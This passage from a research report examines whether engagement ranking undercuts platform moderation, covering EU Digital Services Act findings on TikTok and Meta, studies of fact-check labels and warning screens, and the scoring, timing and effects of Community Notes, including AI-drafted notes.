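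The February findings covered infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations together. The European Commission wrote in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that constant new content can put users' brains into "autopilot mode". It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. The evidence included TikTok's internal data and risk reports, scientific research, and interviews with experts on addiction and other subjects. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and told Stokel-Walker it would challenge them by every means available.

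In July the Commission made much the same case against Meta. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as Reels could lead to compulsive use. Teenagers could easily dismiss their default time limits, and Meta's parental controls worked only for parents with enough skill and time.

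Both cases concern how long people stay on the platforms. They bear only indirectly on whether ranking outweighs moderation, because an addictive feed could consist entirely of harmless videos. Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026) covers findings on children's privacy that the Commission issued later in July. Those findings have even less to do with ranking.

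The November findings are much more relevant to this report. They concern "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches or likes videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission objects that TikTok's software treats such viewing as a positive sign of interest. Epstein and colleagues suspected a similar mistake on X, where people reply to posts they dislike, though on TikTok it can happen without the viewer writing anything.

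Officials told reporters that they had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" and posts from the "SkinnyTok" trend. Removing content could not solve the problem, because no single video was responsible for it. According to Martin, they had also obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and examined roughly 20,000 videos. Psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design assisted them. One official said they had enough information without seeing the exact algorithm.

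The Commission judged all of TikTok's main safeguards ineffective. Martin reports its view that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. In the press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission explains that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something. Suppose, with invented weights, that each full viewing adds one point to a theme's score and each "not interested" subtracts ten. Someone who had watched 40 weight-loss videos would have to reject four to bring the score back to zero, and every further viewing would raise it again.

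That part of the finding is about users' wishes, like Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons, and doesn't involve a moderation signal, but the finding on dispersion does. The Commission says that TikTok's efforts to diversify the feed don't sufficiently reduce how often it recommends similar content. If so, TikTok had identified a harmful pattern and built a safeguard against it, but engagement ranking largely outweighed the safeguard. No other regulator's finding comes as close to an override in the sense used here.

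The size of the failure is unclear, because neither Martin nor the European Commission's short notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, gives a figure for how often TikTok repeats such videos with and without dispersion. Officials said they had to keep their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. This is a sensible precaution for a regulator, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the work.

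In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, conspiracy videos faded from most feeds. This does not necessarily contradict the Commission's findings, because the test accounts were always ready to watch cooking videos instead, and none simulated an interest in sadness or dieting. TikTok had less reason to intervene against political videos, and these showed little sign of fading.

Ignoring viewing time, as proposed, would stop the feed from treating shock as a sign of interest. It would do less for a teenager with an eating disorder who likes diet videos and, if asked, would request more, because that user's stated preferences and viewing time both favor those videos. Only a stronger dispersion rule would change that user's feed.

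TikTok also rejected the November findings, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying they distort its "platform's architecture" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The quoted statement doesn't identify a specific error.

### No final decision yet

None of these findings is a final decision. TikTok and Meta can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators gives its view. The Commission may then issue a final decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, doesn't publish its revenue, but Stokel-Walker cites a report that the company hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion.

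In December 2025 the Commission closed the advertising transparency part of its TikTok investigation without a fine after the company made binding commitments. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the rabbit-hole announcement as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and criticizes the lack of far-reaching consequences from any of them, even though the Commission could already intervene.

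Lawyers have raised a different concern, that the Commission puts public pressure on a company by announcing the design changes it wants before making any decision that a court could review. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) discusses the legality and function of the July findings against Meta.

The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, which would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The rule would limit ranking by viewing time for minors without requiring proof of harm on each platform. But because it prohibits only sole reliance on engagement, a feed that gave engagement 95% of the weight might comply.

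In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million over its paid verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to data. None of these concerns how X ranks posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender to cover the switch to a system based on Grok.

Two announcements on 3 December 2026 concerned Meta. The company accepted binding commitments to simplify the reporting of illegal content and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). The European Commission also accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared billions of times in the EU, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Better reporting tools could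 give Meta more moderation signals, but they wouldn't change how much weight its ranking gives those signals. The Commission said in July that its separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was continuing.

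## Fact-check labels and warning screens: what they do to clicks

A warning label leaves a post visible and clickable, while a warning screen covers it until the user clicks through. People who argue about whether labels work often mean different things. A label might change whether people click on a post, whether they share it, whether they believe it, or how many people see it in total. These outcomes can move separately, because someone who no longer believes a story may still open it out of curiosity. For clicks, the relationship is

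$$\text{clicks} = \text{impressions} \times \text{click-through rate}$$

where impressions are the number of times the platform showed the post. A label acts on the click-through rate. Impressions depend mainly on the ranking and on how many people pass the post on.

### Labels that people overlook

In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) measured clicks directly, using methods from research on browser malware warnings. They asked 40 Princeton students to look up four facts on Google, such as the party of Taiwan's premier. For each fact, they named two websites that had the answer and told the students to start with the first but switch if they wanted. In two of the four searches, a browser extension added a disinformation warning to the first site. Half the students saw a label beside the search result, and the other half saw a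 full-page red screen after clicking the result.

The students clicked past the label in 33 of 40 cases and past the screen in 18 of 40. Since the instructions had sent them to that site, nearly all would presumably have opened it without a warning, so the label had some effect. But 13 of the 20 students in the label group didn't realise they had seen a disinformation warning. Everyone noticed the screen, though seven students thought it was about a virus or some other threat and went back without reading it.

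A second study tested eight warning screens on 238 online workers, who used a simulated search engine. The workers clicked through the warnings 16% of the time. They visited another source in 86% of searches with a warning, compared with 19% without one.

The wording of the screen made no detectable difference to how many people went elsewhere. One design showed a skull and the words "This website is dangerous", and hardly anyone understood that it concerned false information. About as many people still went elsewhere as with the designs that explained the problem. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that much of the effect comes from friction, meaning that going elsewhere is easier than dealing with the screen. If so, a screen placed by mistake on an accurate article would put off nearly as many readers.

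Participants in both studies could easily follow the warning because the facts were obscure, they had no stake in the answers, and they could reach another source with one click. Someone who comes across a scandal about a politician they dislike has less reason to look for another source.

### Facebook's 95%

In April 2020, Facebook reported that people who saw a warning on a Covid-19 post did not go on to view the original content in 95% of cases (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed*). The company had put warnings on about 40 million such posts in March, based on around 4,000 articles by fact-checkers.

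Rosen's 95% figure has no control group, and people scroll past most posts anyway. The warning prevented nine in ten clicks on a link if 50% of people would otherwise have opened it, but none if only 5% would have. Almost everyone who reaches a photo without a screen sees it, so a screen that 95% of people leave closed prevents nearly all the views. Rosen doesn't say how many of the posts were links or images. Facebook could have measured the effect by withholding the warning from a random group of users, but it has published no such comparison alongside the figure.

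The figure also leaves out everyone who saw the post before Facebook labelled it. *How Facebook can Flatten the Curve*, a report by the campaign group Avaaz, found that Facebook could take up to 22 days to demote and label false posts about the virus. Suppose a post gets 900,000 views before the warning and would get another 100,000 without it. Even if the warning stops 95% of those later views, it prevents only 9.5% of the total.

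Some copies of a debunked claim never get a label. Columbia Journalism Review's *Five Days of Facebook Fact-Checking* found more than 1,100 posts on Facebook and Instagram that repeated claims debunked by Facebook's American fact-checking partners, and fewer than half had a label. In Avaaz's sample, Facebook had put no warning on 29% of the English posts, compared with 68% of the Italian ones and 70% of the Spanish ones.

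### Screens that most people open

Instagram blurs some graphic images behind a "sensitive content" screen, and most people in experiments choose to look. In an early study, *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, about 85% of participants uncovered a single screened image. *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) then tested a series of screens in a mock Instagram feed. A similar share uncovered the first image, and 52.7% uncovered every one. Both studies found that the screens did not deter vulnerable people, such as those with more severe symptoms of depression.

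This 85% and Facebook's 5% come from situations that have little in common. Participants looking at a mock feed know that someone wants their reaction to it, and they have nothing more interesting to scroll to. A warning that a story is false also gives people a reason to skip it, whereas a warning that a picture is disturbing may make them curious. Users can choose whether to look past Instagram's screen, so doing so isn't necessarily a failure. The result is worrying mainly for the vulnerable users the screens are supposed to help.

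### Sharing on TikTok

*New prompts to help people consider before they share* (Hernandez, 2021) announced a TikTok banner for videos that fact-checkers had reviewed but could not confirm. Anyone who tries to share such a video also sees a reminder that it is unverified and must choose whether to cancel or share anyway. Hernandez reported that in a test on TikTok, people shared these videos at a 24% lower rate and liked them 7% less.

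Irrational Labs' *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok* says the 24% came from a comparison with a control group, which makes it much better evidence than Facebook's 95%. However, Irrational Labs designed the prompts with TikTok, so it has a stake in the result. Neither company's announcement gives the number of users or the length of the test.

The extra step interrupts sharing but not liking, so the 7% fall in likes roughly indicates what the banner does by itself. Much of the remaining fall in sharing probably comes from friction, as with Kaiser and colleagues' screens. This estimate is rough because people like and share videos for different reasons.

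TikTok may also make an unverified video ineligible for the For You feed. The label's 24% reduction is in the rate of sharing, so it doesn't include the effect of losing that audience. If 2% of a video's 100,000 viewers would otherwise share it, the label alone would reduce shares from 2,000 to 1,520. If the video also lost four-fifths of its views, 304 shares would remain.

### Belief, and what people say they would share

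The largest body of evidence concerns belief. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined data from 21 survey experiments on 14,133 Americans. Participants saw true and false headlines and rated either their accuracy or how likely they would be to share them. A random group saw warning labels on most of the false headlines. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%.

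These are relative reductions. If people would have shared 20 of every 100 false headlines, they would now share about 15.

Labels had a smaller effect on people with little trust in fact-checkers, but they didn't backfire. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) reports that labels reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7% in this group. One explanation it offers for the larger drop in sharing is that people who think the fact-checkers are biased may still not want friends to see them post something marked as false. An earlier review by the same researchers, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023), also concluded that labels generally work across party lines and that their effects depend on the label's design and the content.

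All of this evidence comes from what people say in surveys. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) contrasts such surveys with mock platforms, which can record real clicks and shares, though participants still know they are in an experiment. The survey result for sharing is almost identical to TikTok's 24%, but this looks like a coincidence because the surveys measured intentions to share false headlines, while TikTok measured actual shares of unconfirmed videos and added an extra step before each share.

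When a feed ranks posts using clicks, a sceptic's click raises a post's score as much as a believer's, so a label can make people better informed without reducing the score.

### Posts without a label

Labels can also change how people judge posts without them. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. For a random group, six of the twelve false headlines had the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. Compared with the control group, these people believed the tagged headlines modestly less and the untagged ones somewhat more.

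The reasoning behind this effect can be sensible. A reader might expect 50 of 100 headlines to be true and think that fact-checkers examine 40% of all headlines and never make mistakes. The fact-checkers would then tag 20 of the 50 false headlines. That leaves 80 untagged headlines, 50 of them true, so the chance that an untagged headline is true rises from 50% to 62.5%.

If fact-checkers also mark true headlines as verified, the unmarked headlines are just the unchecked ones. Of these, 30 are true and 30 are false, so an unmarked headline again has a 50% chance of being true. In a second experiment, which asked 1,568 people what they would consider sharing, adding "TRUE" tags removed the effect and even slightly reversed it. But marking every verified story would be expensive on a real platform, and stories awaiting a check would still have no mark.

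How much this matters depends on how many false posts go unlabelled. If, hypothetically, a label lowered belief in a labelled post by 10 percentage points and raised belief in each unlabelled false post by 2, the effects would cancel out once people saw five unlabelled false posts for every labelled one. That ratio is plausible because most false posts never reach a fact-checker. Martel and Rand labelled most of the false headlines in their experiments, so their results apply to a platform that labels a far larger share of false posts than Facebook does.

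David Rand, who worked on both projects, told Quartz that most researchers agree a label makes people believe and share that post less (*The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation*). According to Quartz, they disagree about whether labels reduce the spread of misinformation across a whole platform.

### Labelled tweets that spread further

*Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson, Brown and colleagues, 2021), a well-known study, seems to show labels failing completely. It examined the 1,149 political tweets that Trump posted from 1 November 2020 until Twitter suspended his account on 8 January 2021. Twitter labelled 303 of them and left 830 alone. Users could still retweet a labelled tweet, but Twitter first asked them to add a comment. It took stronger action against the other 16, mostly by covering them with a screen and blocking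 likes, replies and plain retweets.

The blocked tweets spread fastest at first and then stopped, usually within an hour. Labelled and unlabelled tweets gained retweets at similar rates for about two hours, but the labelled ones then spread further and for longer. The labelled tweets also got more likes on average, even though the accounts that retweeted the unlabelled ones had more followers.

Twitter didn't choose which tweets to label at random. It labelled claims about a stolen election, which were probably the tweets that excited Trump's supporters most, and the comparison group was everything else he wrote about politics. An example with click-through rates, again invented, shows how misleading such a comparison can be:

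| Post | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Average unlabelled post | 1% |
| Labelled post | 2% |
| The same post if it had no label | 4% |

The label halved clicks, but an auditor who can observe only the first two rows might conclude that it doubled them. Observing the bottom row requires withholding the label from some users at random. Sanderson and colleagues say their data can't show whether the labels slowed the tweets' spread, did nothing or drew attention to them. The same difficulty applies to Community Notes.

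A labelled tweet's retweets may also include some from before Twitter added the label, because the researchers checked for labels 48 hours after each tweet appeared.

The spread of Trump's labeled tweets doesn't prove that Twitter's engagement ranking overrode its moderation. Twitter meant the label to add context and slow retweeting, and it didn't stop the tweets from spreading. The retweet counts also don't separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from that of Trump's very large following.

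People posted the messages from blocked tweets on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit more often than those from labelled or unlabelled tweets. Of the three groups, the blocked messages drew the most engagement on Facebook but the least on Instagram. People may have been protesting against the block, or these may simply have been the most provocative messages. Either way, measuring exposure only on Twitter overstates what blocking achieved.

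### When ranking cancels the effect of a label

A label can make every viewer less likely to click and still leave total clicks unchanged if the platform shows the post to more people. The next table starts with an unlabelled post that gets a million impressions.

| Case | Impressions | Click-through rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 1 million | 4% | 40,000 |
| Label, same reach | 1 million | 2% | 20,000 |
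| Label, reach doubles | 2 million | 2% | 40,000 |
| Label plus a demotion that halves reach | 0.5 million | 2% | 10,000 |

If a label halves a post's click-through rate but the post is shown twice as often, it gets as many clicks as before, and twice as many people may have seen the headline. This could happen if the label starts an argument and the ranking rewards replies. A ranking that relies heavily on predicted clicks would instead score the labelled post lower, reducing its reach without any deliberate demotion. Which effect is stronger depends on the ranking's weights. A survey experiment can't test this because the researchers choose which headlines every participant sees.

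Meta told British MPs that labelled posts lose "up to 80% to 90%" of their engagement. Facebook also demotes the posts it labels, so this figure combines the effects of both measures, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the loss is due to the label.

*It's the Algorithm* describes a field experiment on the search engine DuckDuckGo that covered more than 463,000 results pages from searches about Russia and Ukraine, in six languages and ten countries. All the pages linked to Russian state-affiliated outlets with a record of publishing false information. To test information panels and ranking changes separately, DuckDuckGo randomly added panels to some pages and moved the outlets' links down on others.

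The panels had no statistically significant effect on clicks to these outlets. One panel, which warned that Russian reporting on Ukraine was heavily censored, increased clicks on other news by less than half a percent. Moving the links down had a much larger effect. The stronger demotion cut the share of pages on which people clicked such a link from 5.84% to 2.90%, and the weaker one cut it by nearly 30%.

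This study is the best evidence that demotion reduces clicks more than information does, because it recorded what people did during ordinary searches. But it isn't a fair test of fact-check labels, because each panel was about the whole page rather than a particular link. That probably made the panels even easier to ignore than the label in Kaiser and colleagues' laboratory. A screen over each link might have reduced clicks much more. The result also may not apply to feeds, which choose posts for people who haven't searched for anything.

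### Labels on AI-generated posts

Newer research tests labels that identify a post as AI-generated without indicating whether it is true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, participants doubted headlines with this label, even when the headlines were true or written by humans, because they assumed AI had written them entirely.

Labels can reduce belief in a post without reducing engagement much. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments on misleading AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in the claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. They reduced the stated likelihood of sharing by less, 0.15 and 0.11, and didn't significantly change the stated likelihood of commenting in either experiment. On a feed that gives comments far more weight than likes, as Facebook's did in 2018, these labels might barely affect a post's score.

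Results for text are similar. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels had limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy. The message was about equally persuasive whether the researchers attributed it to an AI model, a human expert or nobody.

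A label's wording seems to affect sharing. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research in which labels that only disclosed AI origin had little effect on intended engagement, while labels warning that a post might mislead were better at discouraging people from sharing it. It also describes something close to the implied truth effect. Participants who saw labels on AI-generated images became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

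Studies disagree on whether labels reduce engagement. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites a comparison of ten label designs in which none affected engagement, but *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two 2026 papers, by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and by Carney, Riveros and Tully, which report that labels can reduce it. If labels do reduce engagement on real feeds, creators have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, because an engagement ranking would then give less reach to those who disclose it.

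## Community Notes: labels written by users

A Community Note is a short comment, backed by sources, that volunteer users called contributors write about a post on X. X shows the note beneath the post once enough contributors rate it helpful. Twitter started the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so researchers can find out when a note appeared and compare the post's spread before and after. They rarely had this information about the labels that Facebook and Twitter applied themselves.

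### How a note becomes visible

Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple average would let the larger political side decide. The method that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues set out in *Birdwatch* (2022) instead estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's viewpoint. It uses matrix factorisation, which explains a huge and mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note:

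$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note n by rater u, μ is the overall average and $i_u$ is how generous the rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint is $f_u$, the note's slant is $f_n$, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after the software accounts for the other terms. The software chooses the values that best reproduce the real ratings. No one labels the raters as left or right, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the inferred viewpoint closely matches political ideology.

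Suppose μ and $i_u$ add up to 0.5 for everyone, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. One note accuses a Republican senator of lying. Everyone on the left rates it 1 and everyone on the right rates it 0. A slant of −0.5 and a helpfulness of zero reproduce those ratings. Another note gives the true date of an old photograph, and both sides rate it 1, which requires a slant of zero and a helpfulness of 0.5. In June 2024 a note needed a helpfulness of at least 0.4 to appear, so only the note about the photograph would have qualified. The note about the senator would have a helpfulness of zero even if 90 of its 100 raters leaned left and rated it "helpful".

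The software also pulls every note's score towards zero, so that a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme score. Li and Bakker explain that this pull stays constant while each rating adds evidence to offset it. In a simplified version with an invented penalty, a note that everyone rates helpful would score 0.5 × n/(n + 2.5) after n ratings, or 0.33 after five, 0.40 after ten and 0.48 after fifty. On X, a note generally needs at least ten ratings to appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme.

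These rules make notes hard to manipulate but also slow. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, attribute part of the delay to how the model weighs raters. After accounting for ideology, it gives every rater equal influence on a note's estimated quality, regardless of how good their judgement is.

### What the ranking does with a noted post

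X says on its help page that notes do not represent its viewpoint, and that it will not label, remove or otherwise address a post with a note unless the post breaks its rules. The page doesn't mention ranking. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark*, published in March 2025, reports that Twitter never lowered the ranking of posts with notes, but that a note can still reduce a post's reach by lowering engagement. Readers can't tell from X's published code whether X now lowers the ranking of these posts. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reports researchers' view that the January 2026 release didn't offer the transparency they would need to understand how X works.

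On 7 April 2025, Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and began to publish notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's algorithm as its starting point. In *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), Meta acknowledged that it had often reduced the distribution of fact-checked posts, and promised that notes "won't impact who can see the content or how widely it can be shared". Meta's help page, *Community Notes*, still included this promise in September 2026.

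The fact-checking penalties still apply in other countries. The April 2025 version of Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* describes them:

| | Fact-checker rates a post false (outside the US) | Contributors approve a note (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the feed | Meta may lower it | No change |
| Explore, Suggested Posts and Reels | Meta filters the post out | No change |
| Near-identical copies | Same treatment as the original | Meta adds the note if contributors agree |
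| Repeat offenders | All their posts rank lower for 90 days | No penalty |

When Meta removed fact-check labels for users in the United States, it also stopped demoting fact-checked posts for them, apart from certain hoaxes, and stopped giving strikes to American accounts that share such posts.

Meta told Platformer that a note does not mean a post is false, only that people thought it needed context, and that it wanted to move away from a "punitive" system. The first point is fair, since some notes only date a photograph or explain a joke, which is no reason to hide a post. But other notes do establish that a post is false, and Meta could demote only those posts. Meta currently keeps advertisements away from posts with notes, but it does not show those posts to users any less.

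Both companies have decided that notes should not limit a post's reach, so engagement ranking can make a post with a note popular without overriding company policy.

### Fewer reposts, but nearly as many views

*Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) analysed around 285,000 notes and found that adding a note to a post cut later retweets by almost half and reduced replies and quotes by less.

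In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and others studied 237,180 English-language posts for which somebody had proposed a note. They estimate that displaying a note reduced subsequent reposts by 61.2% on average. The preprint, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), estimates a 62.0% reduction and describes the method in detail.

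The researchers matched each post that displayed a note to a similar post whose proposed notes had never appeared, using features such as topic, sentiment and the author's number of followers. They treated the matched post as if a note had appeared on it at the same age, then compared how reposting changed in the two groups. For example, if reposts of noted posts fell from 100 an hour to 19, while reposts of the matched posts fell from 100 to 50 because the posts were getting old, the note would have cut reposts by 62%, from an expected 50 to 19.

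Reposts were down 38.6% in the first hour after a note appeared and 68.2% in the twelfth. A ranking that responds to falling engagement could explain this growing effect, but the study didn't test this. Notes were less effective on accounts with many followers (55.8%, against 69.2% for smaller accounts) and on political posts (57.8%, against 63.6% for other subjects).

The two groups had followed similar paths in the hours before the notes appeared, which supports the comparison. But it isn't a randomised experiment. The matched posts had failed to get a note that both sides accepted, perhaps because they were less clearly false. A news report debunking a claim could also lead contributors to agree on a note and other people to stop sharing the claim at about the same time, and the analysis would attribute the drop in sharing to the note.

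In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues used synthetic controls. For each noted post, they combined other posts into a weighted blend that had gained engagement at the same pace until the note appeared. They then used the blend's later engagement to estimate what would have happened without the note. By this method, reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, likes by about 44%, replies by just over a fifth and views by about 14%.

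Views are the best measure of exposure, and they fell much less than reposts. If views drop from 100 to 86 and reposts from 100 to 54, reposts per view fall by about 37%. Most of the decline in reposting therefore came from people who saw the post and chose not to repost it. The modest fall in views fits the explanation that X doesn't demote noted posts, and that they lose reach only because fewer people repost or react to them. A strong demotion would have reduced views far more.

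Replies per view fell by only about a tenth, so a note does little to reduce replies, which X's ranking weights far more heavily than likes.

Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts, which ends a post's spread however highly it would have been ranked. Chuai and colleagues measured this by comparing posts whose notes scored just above the display threshold with posts whose notes scored just below it. These posts should be nearly alike apart from the visible note. In the published version, summarised in University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, a displayed note increased the likelihood of deletion by 94.3%. Renault and colleagues found an increase of 80%, while a study described by the University of Rochester found one of 32%. Most authors still leave their posts up. In Chuai and colleagues' preprint, 17.3% of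 posts with displayed notes had disappeared, compared with 9.8% of the others.

Correcting users doesn't seem to reduce how often they post misleading content afterward (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

### Too late for most of the spread

Half of a post's reposts in its first 36 hours arrive within about six hours. The median note in the preprint appeared 18.1 hours after the post, and the average delay was 61.4 hours because some notes took days. Only 13.5% of displayed notes appeared within 5.75 hours, the half-life of posts without a displayed note.

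The delay removes most of the benefit. If three-quarters of a post's reposts have already happened, a 62% cut in the remaining quarter prevents only 15.5% of the total. Chuai and colleagues similarly estimate that notes prevented 15.3% of reposts over 36 hours for the average noted post. Such a post received 1,793 reposts instead of a predicted 2,239. If every note had appeared two hours after the post, the reduction would have been 53.1%. Notes that took more than 24 hours to appear had no statistically significant effect on the total.

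Only 10.1% of the proposed notes in the preprint received the contributor ratings needed for display. Because several people often write notes on the same post, about 15% of the posts ended up with a visible note. If notes prevented 446 reposts of each of the 36,073 posts that displayed one, they prevented about 16 million in total. That is less than 4% of the more than 431 million reposts that all posts in the study received, with or without displayed notes. This is a rough estimate of the combined effect of delay and low coverage. Some of the posts without displayed notes were accurate, so the 4% figure understates how well notes deal with false posts, by an unknown amount.

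This small total effect helps explain why an earlier study seems to contradict the others. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared engagement before and after Twitter expanded the programme, and found no statistically significant reduction in retweets or likes of misleading posts. It tested the effect of the programme as a whole, whereas the later studies tested the effect of a note on the post that carries it. The programme was also new, and in the preprint, notes cut later reposts by only about 25% in each of the first two months, compared with 70.5% by the last month.

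Delay does the most damage when false claims spread quickly during a crisis. According to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, the British think tank Demos found that notes were largely invisible to users during the UK riots in the summer of 2024 and failed to mitigate the false information that fuelled the riots.

### Notes drafted by AI

Since September 2025, X has let developers run AI systems that propose notes, while human contributors still decide which ones appear. By September 2026, the daily number of displayed notes had risen by 86%, according to Miller and colleagues. The largest AI writer, which the Community Notes team runs, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones in June 2026. Humans had proposed no notes on 42% of the posts with a displayed note.

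AI can write a note quickly, but it first has to receive the post. X sends AI writers posts that users have flagged, for example by requesting a note or asking Grok whether a claim is true. In the largest of these feeds, the median post was about three hours old when AI writers received it. In the smallest, which contains the posts with the strongest demand for a note, it was ten hours old. When the team's AI and another writer both proposed notes that stayed up on the same post, the AI was first 60% of the time. This should make notes appear sooner, but the paper gives no new figure for the delay between a post and its displayed note, so nobody outside X can say how much of the 18-hour median delay remains.

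An experiment from outside the company shows how much a late start reduces a note's chance of appearing. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes that their AI writer proposed between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters of all political leanings found the AI notes more helpful on average, by about ten percentage points among centrists and by less on the right. Yet only 13.07% of the AI notes appeared, compared with 18.02% of the human ones.

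At that time, X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the human note usually came first and collected more ratings (a median of 51, compared with 22 for AI notes). The scoring penalty then lowered the AI notes' scores. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18).

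More notes also need more raters. Among notes that remain undecided, 54% have fewer than ten ratings, so they have almost no chance of being displayed, however good they are. The team's AI writer saves raters' time by skipping posts that are unlikely to get a displayed note and by deleting its own weak proposals, sometimes after only three or four ratings. X sets an AI writer's daily limit by the number of its notes that are displayed, minus those rated unhelpful, as a share of all the notes it writes. A writer at 20% may propose 500 notes a day, and one at 10% may propose 50.

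These rules are efficient, but they give an AI writer little reason to write notes on false posts that the two political sides won't agree about. The number of notes could therefore keep rising while the most divisive false posts still have none. The displayed notes seem to be reliable. Miller and colleagues cite a study that examined displayed notes about Covid-19 vaccines and found that 97% were entirely accurate.

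### Meta's notes beyond the United States

Meta's version has two features that could partly make up for a late note. Meta notifies some of the people who reposted or commented on a post before its note appeared, and it can add the note to identical or nearly identical posts. No published study measures the effect of either feature. According to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X releases data on its contributors but Meta and TikTok do not, so outsiders can't check how active those two programmes are. Meta told the Board that it had "limited data from the US beta rollout" (Oversight Board, *Board to Review Meta’s Plans to Expand Community Notes*, 2025).

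The Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, finds that notes could improve discussion if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports the Board's warning that expanding notes everywhere could cause real harm in conflict zones, repressive states and countries approaching elections.

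Meta has since begun recruiting contributors in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, which both have authoritarian governments. Former Twitter executives told Platformer that notes had been relatively rare outside the United States, and some suspected that people feared X would share their identities with their governments. Meta says it will start publishing notes in these countries, and move away from fact-checkers there, once it is confident the system works well. Meta now demotes false posts in these countries after a fact-checker's verdict. If it keeps the American rules, it will stop doing so there too.

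## How the audit methods compare and how each can mislead

Auditors have used a few designs to study Facebook, YouTube, X, TikTok and Instagram, and similar-looking results can mean quite different things depending on the design. One example is the amplification paradox on YouTube, where test accounts and records of real viewing seemed to give conflicting results.

| Design | What it observes | What it can prove | Cost | Typical error |
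|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Recommendations to a scripted account | The recommender will show this content to someone who behaves this way | Low | The account behaves unlike a person |
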